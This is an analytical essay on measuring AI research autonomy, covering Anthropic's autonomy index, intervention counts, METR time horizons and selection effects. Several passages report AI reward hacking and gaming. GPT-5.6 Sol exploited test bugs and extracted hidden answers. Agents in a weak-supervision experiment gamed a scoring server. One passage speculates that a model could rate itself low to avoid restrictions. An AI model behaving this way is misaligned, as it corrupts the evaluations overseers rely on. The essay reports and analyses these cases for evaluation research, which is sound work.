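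Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. Claude and a staff member chose the same level 59% of the time, while two staff members did so 35% of the time. Claude's rating was within one level of the staff member's in 97% of cases.

It may seem odd that people agreed with the model more than with one another, but there is a simple way to get these numbers. Imagine that each category has a correct level, that Claude always finds it, and that each employee finds it 59% of the time. If employees never make the same mistake, two of them agree in

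$$0.59^2 \approx 35\%$$

of cases, which is the figure Anthropic reported. So the results are consistent with a judge that is more accurate than any single employee.

They are just as consistent with a judge that reproduces the usual opinion at Anthropic, whether or not that opinion is right. Agreement can reveal random errors but not errors that everyone shares. For example, staff might tend to forget the ten minutes they spent rescuing an agent. Their records would then leave out the rescue, and Claude, which works from those records, would give the same inflated rating as the staff.

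The 97% agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because it includes ratings that are one level apart. A judge that gave every category a 3 would agree by this standard with anybody who answered 2, 3 or 4. The headline figure depends on the difference between collaborating and leading, which is only one level. If the judge rated a tenth of the true level 3 work one level too high, the real share at level 4 would be about 19% rather than 26%, and all of those errors would still count as agreement.

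Claude put nothing at level 5, so the comparison can't show whether it would recognise autonomous work. Anthropic would have to test that separately, for instance with cases where people had secretly helped and cases where they hadn't, before anyone tied a pause to the result.

The comparison also tests only the last step of the method and can't show that the 15,000 tasks represent the company's research. Work that leaves a written trace is easy to reconstruct, but a researcher who rejects a bad idea over lunch may leave no record, so the index could miss some of the judgement that people still supply. It could also be biased in the other direction and be slow to reflect level 5 work, because Anthropic started from the records of human staff, which might not include tasks that agents already did entirely alone.

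### From many ratings to one threshold

Sixty or 378 ratings don't trigger anything until someone writes a rule for combining them. Let *r*<sub>i</sub> be the rating of task *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> its share of the work. A threshold could use the average, the share of work at or above some level *k*, or the lowest rating:

$$\text{average} = \sum_i w_i r_i \qquad \text{share}_k = \sum_{i:\,r_i \geq k} w_i \qquad \text{minimum} = \min_i r_i$$

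These rules can give very different answers about the same company. The table compares three companies whose research consists of ten equally large tasks.

| Ratings | Average | Share at 5 | Share at 4 or above | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 5, one at 3 | 4.8 | 90% | 90% | 3 |
| Eight at 5, two at 4 | 4.8 | 80% | 100% | 4 |
| All ten at 4 | 4.0 | 0% | 100% | 4 |

A company can average 4.8 out of 5 and still need a person to direct the AI closely in every project. This is true of the company in the top row if its task at level 3 is deciding which results to believe, and its research then stops whenever that person is away. The company in the middle row has the same average and less work at level 5, but it is closer to research without people because its staff only need to supervise and approve.

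Another weakness of the average is that it treats every step as equally large, although the levels only give an order. It rises as much when AI becomes slightly useful for a task it had never helped with as when AI no longer needs a supervisor. Anthropic's results for August give an average between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on where the remaining work lies, but this figure is not very informative.

If a threshold says "without humans", the minimum rating must be 5, because a single necessary task at level 4 means that a person is still involved. But the minimum doesn't distinguish the two lower rows of the table, so it gives little warning. The share of research at a given level gives more warning. A company could start preparing when half of its research reaches level 4, well before any of it is autonomous.

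Taken literally, the minimum is also nearly impossible to reach. If all 378 of Anthropic's most specific categories were truly at level 5 and the judge wrongly marked down just 1% of them at random, the chance of at least one false low rating would be

$$1 - 0.99^{378} \approx 98\%$$

If the lowest task rating sets the overall result, a company could cite one low-rated category for years as evidence that it hasn't reached the threshold. The natural fix is to apply the minimum only to tasks that are essential to research, and to have several raters recheck any that seem to be holding the result down. The list of essential tasks would include choosing the experiment and validating the result, but not formatting slides for a meeting. Someone has to draw up this list before the ratings come in, because otherwise a company near the threshold could label a low-rated task essential to stay below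 it.

If the rule uses an average or a share, the result also depends on how tasks are weighted. A decision to start a large training run might take an afternoon and commit tens of millions of dollars. It would hardly count if tasks were weighted by working hours, but it could outweigh a month of coding if they were weighted by the money at stake. Using the lowest rating among essential tasks avoids this problem, which is another reason to prefer it.

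### New tasks and other routes

A frozen basket of tasks gets out of date because people move to new tasks when AI takes over old ones, and an index based on July 2026 can't include work that nobody did then. This shift is already happening on a small scale. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI systems grew from 10% of interactive sessions at Anthropic in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

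If agents eventually did all 100 hours of work in the old basket without help, and people spent 25 hours on new tasks that AI couldn't handle, the frozen index would show complete autonomy, while an updated one would show 80%. The frozen basket has a similar problem when applied to earlier periods. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, describes a chart that goes back to August 2025, eleven months before the records used to define its categories, and some of that work may barely have existed then.

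Constantly updating the task list would recreate the problem with the junior researcher, whose job gets harder to automate as AI takes over the easy parts. The best solution is probably to publish both a frozen list and an updated one. The frozen list shows how much of a known body of work AI has taken over, and the updated list shows whether research still needs people. A threshold for research without people should use the updated list.

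AI research might also stop resembling human research. Epoch AI gives the example of memos, which human researchers write to summarise their findings but AI systems may never need, since they may have other ways of communicating. The autonomy rating for memo writing would then stay low, and a strict minimum would keep the company below the threshold even though the task was no longer needed. More seriously, AI systems might make progress by a route that no list based on human work includes, in which case, Epoch AI concedes, the list would "completely miss the action". Better task descriptions can't fix that, but a separate condition on the pace of progress could, since it applies however the progress comes about.

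An AI that can do every task on the list may still be unable to complete a project. It might write code, run experiments and analyse results without help when given the right materials for each, yet lose track of the project's aim between tasks. The list could include linking the tasks together as a task of its own, but a rater would have to watch whole projects to judge it. So perfect ratings should probably lead to a trial on complete projects before anyone concludes that the AI can do research autonomously.

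### The model as its own judge

In Anthropic's index, Claude gathers the evidence about Claude and then rates it. Separate models do the two jobs, which helps if one makes a random mistake, but they may share blind spots. In principle, a model could also rate itself too low to avoid new restrictions. The comparison with staff offers some protection against this, although the staff work for the same company.

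Outside evaluation could improve. Campbell reports that Anthropic thinks other labs could reproduce the index with third-party validation, and Ghaffary reports that the company plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to its employees'. Such access can change a verdict. For example, METR had read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report when it questioned whether the July models were below the early warning threshold. Even with access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence on acceleration had several plausible interpretations, and it writes that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

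In September 2026 the index had no automatic consequences, so Anthropic had little to gain from a low rating, and a high one might have impressed investors. A pause tied to level 5 would give Anthropic a reason to stay below that level. The easiest way to do so would be to have a person click "approve" at the end of every task. An outside rater who saw only the final ratings couldn't distinguish this from real supervision. The rater would also need records of what people did during each run, including how often the approval step changed anything.

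## Interventions, unsupervised time and reliability

Records of an agent's run can show how often a person stepped in, how long people left the agent alone and whether it succeeded. A definition of autonomous research could set a threshold for any of these. For example, it might allow one intervention per project, require a week without supervision, or require success on 80% of month-long tasks. Such numbers depend on the people, the software and the choice of tasks as well as on the model, even though they look more objective than a rating from 0 to 5.

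### What an intervention can be

An intervention is a single human action during a run that changes, corrects or permits what the AI does next. For example, an agent might be comparing two ways to train a small model. A researcher notices that the agent has mixed test questions into the training data and corrects it by telling it to start again. Later the agent asks which of two datasets to use, and she answers. It requests eight more chips, and she approves. After seeing the early results, she changes the aim to put memory use ahead of accuracy.

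A simple count gives four interventions: the correction, the answer, the approval and the change of aim. Only the correction clearly shows that the agent made a mistake and hadn't caught it. The answer may have supplied judgement that the agent lacked, or just a fact that nobody had told it. The company's spending rules required the approval, and the change of aim would have interrupted an excellent human researcher too.

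Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how common each kind is. It covers users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and includes a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude sorted by reason. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% changed the requirements. In another 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and 11% of these stops were to get approval. A raw count of interruptions would therefore greatly overstate how often people had to fix the agent's work. However, most of these sessions were ordinary programming, and the proportions could be quite different in AI research.

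### The overseer's habits

Different users can produce very different intervention counts with the same model. Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) The agent therefore looks more autonomous with an experienced user if approvals count as interventions, but less autonomous if only interruptions count.

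Anthropic thinks experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, though these users may also attempt harder tasks. A 40-action session would have 40 interventions under the default settings, and perhaps two if the user approves every action automatically and only makes corrections.

The number of interventions also depends on how readily the agent asks for help. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest work as on the easiest. A developer could lower the count by training a model to guess instead, so a threshold that allowed very few interventions would be easiest for an overconfident model to cross.

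Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The success rate matters here because a fall in interventions alone could mean that people had stopped paying attention. But fewer interventions may not mean less human work. In a January note on the limits of its own methods, METR (2026) warned that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. If six interventions of five minutes each become three of fifteen minutes, the count halves but the human time rises from 30 minutes to 45. A definition that limits human help should therefore state the minutes and the kind of help as well as the number of interventions.

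Similar counts for driverless cars are hard to compare. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report disengagements, occasions when the automated system fails or the safety driver has to take over. People have often ranked companies by miles per disengagement, but one company may test in quiet suburbs and another in the middle of San Francisco. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will probably report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if its cars are better. Companies also have some latitude in deciding which takeovers were necessary for safety. Intervention counts from AI companies are even harder to compare, because the companies have no shared definition of an intervention and research has no equivalent of a mile.

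### What OpenAI counted

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on interventions in its own research organisation. It grouped the tasks researchers gave to agents by how long a person would probably have taken, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several groups. But in the six months before publication, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention.

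This sets an upper limit on how much of that work the agents did alone. Even if they succeeded at every task in which no one intervened, they did fewer than half without help, and if they succeeded at 70% of those tasks, the share was below 35%. But the agents might have been able to do more alone, since a researcher who looked in and told an agent to use a newer dataset may have turned an unaided success into an assisted one. OpenAI also didn't report how many interventions were corrections, or separate tasks that needed one intervention from tasks that needed ten.

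The exclusions probably make the agents look more independent than they were. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Whether a training script ran is usually easy to classify, but whether a research direction was worth pursuing is harder to classify, so the remaining tasks were probably more like engineering than the average research task. The chart of success rates over time also omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which may remove some of the rarest and longest tasks. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage its projects.

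### Three lengths of time for one run

The length of time for which an AI "worked autonomously" can mean how long it ran, how long people left it alone, or how long a person would have needed to do the same task. For example, an engineer might give an agent a task at 6 p.m. and check the result at 9 a.m. the next day. If the agent finished in one hour and a person would have needed eight, the reported figure could be one, fifteen or eight hours.

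Anthropic measured how long Claude Code runs in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes in early January 2026. That figure then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and many people had returned from a holiday to more tightly defined work.

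The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that users were gradually giving Claude more freedom and that models could already handle more autonomy than people allowed them. Both claims are plausible, but a smooth rise is not strong evidence for them, because users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do.

Running time is a poor measure of autonomy because it depends on the model's speed. Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models writes 2.5 times as fast. In this mode, a 45-minute turn spent entirely on writing would take 18 minutes, although the agent would do the same work with the same amount of help. In AI research, running time can also overstate autonomy because it includes time spent waiting. An agent that starts a three-day training job, checks it twice and reports the result has run for three days but made only a handful of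 decisions. Totals across several agents are even harder to interpret. The 800 cumulative hours in Anthropic's weak supervision experiment would have taken 80 hours if ten agents had worked at once.

How long people leave an agent alone depends on how much they trust it, how busy they are and how much damage it could do. When other companies' software used Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. One reason for the drop is that people don't want to approve hundreds of steps, so a long unsupervised run doesn't show that the agent was reliable enough to be left alone. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could work unsupervised for up to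 six days, and expert reviewers rejected both of their papers.

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counts actions instead of time. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, each instruction from a user set off around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. This figure doesn't depend on the model's speed, but it does depend on the user, with novices getting about five actions per instruction and experts about twelve. People also made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. An agent can therefore take many steps without interruption after somebody has already made the important choices.

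### How METR fits a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is based on how long a task would take a person. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of nearly five hours when only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. The two figures are compatible because the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed.

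METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

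Here *S* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can have very different success rates on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of around two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

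The tasks are self-contained, so a "two-hour" task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster. The horizon also varies greatly between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter.

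The agent gets no help during METR's tests, and none of the tasks involve going back and forth with a person. The tests seem well suited to a definition of research without people, but human researchers get regular feedback on long projects. METR therefore can't say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or with none at all.

### Why Claude Opus 4.5 had such a short 80% horizon

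If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its chance of success would fall like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon would be its half-life. Ord (2025) proposed this model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* The horizon at any success rate *p* is then

$$t_p = h \times \log_2\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)$$

which gives 0.32*h* for 80% and about 0.014*h* for 99%.

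On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09, less than a third of what the half-life model predicts.

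| Success rate | Horizon if failure were equally likely in every minute | Horizon on a METR-type curve through the 50% and 80% values |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

The seven-second figure is only an extrapolation. METR thinks measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost all of them free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99% at any length.

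Part of the gap arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on familiar tasks and 30 minutes on unfamiliar ones, and half of all tasks are of each kind, its overall 50% horizon is about 2 hours 50 minutes and its 80% horizon about 22 minutes. That is a ratio of 0.13, even though failure is equally likely in every minute within each kind. METR's data fits this explanation. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in which repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

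The curve may also exaggerate the gap. It has only two parameters, so it can't fit results on short and long tasks separately. When a model begins to solve a few very long tasks, the curve flattens, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the model has become no worse at short tasks.

Another possible explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Ord came to favour this explanation in 2026. Zhao shows that the curve can't support it, because a curve as flat as the one for Opus 4.5 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Repeated runs are more informative. If the rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds. For five frontier models on METR's older tasks, two runs of a task both succeeded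 more often than one run of a task twice as long, which is evidence against a falling failure rate. On the newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times, and the analysis relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

If an agent always fails at the same tasks, running it again won't help, but a company can learn which tasks to give it, and the agent may already be close to autonomous on those. If it fails at random, the company can run each task several times and keep a result that passes a check. Two agents with the same time horizon could therefore need quite different amounts of supervision.

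A policy that refers to an 80% horizon should also say how to calculate it. It could mean the task length at which the agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on a typical task, or the length at which it succeeds in 80% of runs across the whole mix of easy and hard tasks. According to an analysis by Moss (2026), summarised by Zhao, allowing for differences in difficulty changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, favoured the calculation across the whole mix. That calculation is also more useful for a threshold, because a company that hands its research to an agent hands over the hard tasks as well.

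### Where the tasks run out

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured the human time for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit in the spring. A proposal to halt development at a two-month horizon (about 330 working hours) would depend on measuring a horizon about twenty times that limit.

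Time horizon estimates become imprecise well before the limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

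A model can cross a threshold without changing if the tasks used to measure it change. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 138 minutes on the old tasks and 214 minutes on the new ones. If a policy had required safeguards at three hours, GPT-5 would have been below the threshold in 2025 and above it in January 2026.

METR could add longer tasks. It pays people at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. A frontier company could easily afford hundreds of these attempts. It is harder to find experienced programmers who can leave their jobs for four weeks, and better models may be out by the time they finish.

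When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, cheating made the measurements harder to interpret. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

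| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model does useful research, since an answer obtained by cheating is worthless. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so this method can underestimate its capability. Discarding the runs left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI R&D, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

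### Fifteen minutes of real research

OpenAI's data on its own researchers gives a much shorter horizon than METR's tests. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reads the company's chart as showing that agents succeeded without intervention 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and only 86% of the time on shorter tasks. METR estimated an 80% horizon of about three hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam used a rule of thumb from Epoch AI to estimate about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the horizon he read from OpenAI's chart.

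Naam acknowledges that the tasks are not the same. Some of the difference also comes from the definition of success. METR's agents work where nobody can step in, while a researcher at OpenAI can interrupt an agent that would have recovered alone, or change her mind about what she wants. Naam counts both as a failure to finish unaided, so 15 minutes probably underestimates what the agents could do if left alone. On the other hand, OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes, which may have removed some of the hardest work. Real research also requires knowledge of earlier projects, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people grade their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. The difference between tests and real research is very likely large, but the factor of 16 is only a rough guide.

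AI that can complete only short tasks without human help could still speed up research a lot. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November essay, contrasts Naam's argument with METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, where people still directed the research.

### A condition that combines the measures

A threshold for research without people could combine all three measures in a condition like this one:

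> The system completes at least 80% of a random sample of 200 tasks from the company's current research, each of which would take a skilled researcher about 40 hours. Between the initial brief and the final result, nobody reads its work, corrects it, answers its questions, approves its actions or changes its goal.

The condition sets no minimum number of unsupervised hours, because a minimum would penalise a fast system. People must leave the system alone for the whole run, however long it takes. If the system asks a question, the test software could send a fixed reply telling it to use its own judgement, so that a model doesn't fail merely because its developer trained it to ask. The company would also have to grant any permissions in advance. Otherwise its own rule that a person must approve large computing jobs could stop every run, and the company could report a score near zero for a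 very capable system.

Even with 200 tasks, chance affects the score. A system that would succeed 80% of the time in the long run would usually score between 74% and 86%, and would score below the 80% threshold about half the time. If the company had to show that its system was below 80%, instead of waiting for proof that it was above, it would need a score of about 74% or less.

The company could still influence the result through the brief. If engineers wrote 30 pages that settled every important choice, the system could pass with little judgement of its own. The company could also assemble a "40-hour task" from forty unrelated one-hour repairs. METR excludes such collections because anyone could divide the work among forty people, but a company that chose its own tasks might not. Training can also distort the score. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data in 2025 contained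 only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, and their topics were public, so a lab could train for them, perhaps unintentionally. Tasks from current research are harder to train for, but outsiders can't easily inspect them or check how long they would take a person.

A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose unusually hard tasks and claim they take 40 hours. The claim would be hard to disprove, because by then the company's researchers would have done such work with AI for years and might no longer know how long it takes without AI.

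A low score wouldn't show that the system has little effect on research. If it needed one two-minute answer in every task, it would score zero while saving nearly all of the 40 hours. And a system that passed with exactly 80% would still fail 40 of the 200 tasks. Researchers could redo those 40 if the system reported which ones they were, but they would have to check every result if it presented all 200 as successes.

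## Separating human steering from the AI's contribution

A system can finish a task without intervention even though people did the hardest part of the research before the run began, for example by choosing a question they already knew was promising. People may also keep one good result afterwards and discard the rest. Suppose a lab announces that its agents found a training method that uses 20% less computing. The agents might be able to find another one next month unaided, or they might have succeeded only because a researcher told them where to look and threw away forty worse answers. The result is the same either way, so it can't show what the AI can do alone.

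### Where steering enters

People can steer a research project at six points. If an agent has to find a better way to filter training data, for example, the steering could look like this:

- Choosing the problem. A researcher picks data filtering because she suspects that there are easy gains left in it.
- Writing the scoring rule. She decides that a filter is good if a small model trained on the filtered data does well on three particular tests.
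- Supplying background. The agent starts with working code, a reading list and a note about two approaches that failed last year.
- Correcting course. Halfway through, she tells the agent that it has been deleting all the Portuguese text.
- Selecting an output. Six agents produce six filters, and she keeps the one that looks most sensible.
- Checking the result. She trains a larger model on the filtered data to find out whether the gain is real.

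Intervention counts mainly capture course corrections during a run. Most other human steering happens before or after the run, so it doesn't appear in the run's log.

A good scoring rule can replace much of the other human steering, because the agent can use it to correct its own course and pick its best output. A report that nobody intervened may then be true, even though whoever wrote the rule provided that help in advance. Grading a finished result isn't steering, because it doesn't affect the result. But a researcher is steering if they send the result back for repair, or quietly drop it and report a better one.

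### The weak supervision experiment

Anthropic's agents ran autonomously in the April 2026 experiment on weak supervision, but people had steered the project at nearly all of these points. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days, and that the human researchers who recovered 23% were two of the paper's authors.

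The two people tuned four methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The 23% is therefore more a baseline for existing methods than a measure of what good researchers could come up with in a week.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, the company deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. The research team also built the datasets, tried to remove shortcuts from them, gave the agents working code for the earlier methods, and set up a server that scored each attempt. On two of the three datasets, maths and coding, the agents found ways to score well without using the weak supervisor at all. On maths, for instance, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. People recognised that such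 solutions defeated the purpose of the research, so they had the agents search for methods only on the third dataset, which involved judging chat replies.

The starting directions that people supplied had a large effect. Each agent received a different, intentionally vague one, such as using tools that inspect a model's inner workings or changing the weight of different training examples. A second team of nine agents, given no such directions, quickly settled on similar ideas and reached somewhat less than 69%, almost three times the human baseline. The vague directions apparently added at least 28 percentage points, more than the human baseline itself, although chance may explain some of the gap because there was only one team of each kind. When the researchers gave more detailed help by prescribing a fixed workflow, the agents did worse because they could no longer test an idea with little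 effort before committing to it.

The scoring server probably inflated the 97% somewhat. Agents could submit unlimited attempts, and Wen and colleagues concede that this let them tune their methods to the test data. In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that scored best by chance, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some of the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, which is another form of human checking.

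People then tested whether the methods worked elsewhere. The best one recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on coding, while the second-best recovered 75% on maths and made coding worse. When the team tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training systems, the gain was half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report describes it as one that had recovered 78%. If the full report is right, the 97% method was never tried in production. Wen and colleagues suspect the result reflects their poor use of the method rather than a fundamental limitation.

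The experiment is good evidence that agents can search for a method once people have supplied the problem, the data, the score and a variety of starting points. It can't show whether the agents could have managed without these. The agents whose papers the original NeurIPS authors rejected had no score to work towards and did far worse.

### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), measured the effect of one kind of steering. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each for about 30 minutes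 on one chip and receiving a score. For all ten behaviours, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

People again chose the failures, picked small models that had room to improve, and inspected the benchmarks by hand. They also wrote the scoring rule, which took the geometric mean of the progress on three to five benchmarks, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, their methods didn't generalise, so some of the credit for the methods that did belongs to the people who wrote the rule.

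For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour and the researchers 20%. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For that reason, Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. People would probably also have done much better with 150 scored attempts, but at the study's rate of $150 an hour, a researcher who spent an hour on each would have cost $22,500 per failure. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use.

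The more informative comparison was between 30 runs in which agents started from one of the researchers' ideas and another 30 in which they chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, so the study detected no benefit from having a person choose the direction on these tasks.

The August experiment differed from the April one in ways that may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. The August agents ran on a newer model and started with a survey of published research, compiled by other agents, so human ideas reached every run through the literature. Chen and colleagues point out that their comparison can show only whether it matters who picks an idea, not whether human ideas help. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the survey cut the share of the gap that the agents closed from 29% to 21%.

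The August study also had more success with a production model. In about 60 hours, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version. In that trial, people had limited the agents to creating training data and did not let them propose new training methods.

### One success in fifty runs

Selection can make an unreliable system look dependable. Imagine a system that succeeds in only 5% of its runs, and a lab that runs it 50 times. Each run has a 95% chance of failure, so the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 8%. The chance of at least one success is

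$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

If someone at the lab can recognise a successful run, the lab will almost certainly have something to publish. If nobody can, and the lab picks a run at random, it will pick a successful one 5% of the time. The AI is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the number of attempts and the lab's ability to tell a good result from a bad one.

It therefore matters who or what selects the successful runs. If a program can identify them, as the scoring server did in April, the AI and the program together form a system that succeeds 92% of the time and costs as much as 50 runs. If identifying them takes an expert, the AI's own success rate is still 5%. Sakana's staff gave this kind of help when they chose which of the AI Scientist's papers to submit.

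Mathematics offers a well-documented case. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes proofs, checks them and revises them. In December 2025 they gave it 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could reach a definite verdict on 200 of these:

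| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for a reading of the question that Erdős didn't intend | 50 |
| Correct, but the solution was already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

Aletheia narrowed 700 questions down to 212 answers, and people narrowed those to four. When Aletheia offered a solution, it correctly answered the intended question only 6.5% of the time, so reporting only the four could give the false impression that it routinely solves open problems. Feng and colleagues published the failures because announcements of this kind usually cover only successes. They add that the model behind these answers was substantially weaker than the one they had a few weeks later.

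When scores are noisy, picking the best result also exaggerates how good it is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. The remedy is to retest the selected method on a measure that was not used to select it, as Chen and colleagues did with a separate behavioural audit.

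### Grading autonomy in mathematics

Google DeepMind (2026) suggested in February that mathematicians classify AI-assisted results by significance and by how much the AI contributed. Feng and colleagues sketch five levels of significance, from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough, and three degrees of AI contribution, which are primarily human, collaboration, and essentially autonomous. They rate the four new Erdős solutions as essentially autonomous, three with negligible novelty and one with minor novelty. They rate five other results as publishable research, two of them primarily human, two collaborations, and one essentially autonomous. They place no results at the two highest levels of significance.

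Rating the AI's contribution separately from the importance of the result is an improvement. On a single scale, a small AI contribution can look impressive because the theorem is important, and a trivial result can look important because the AI worked fully autonomously.

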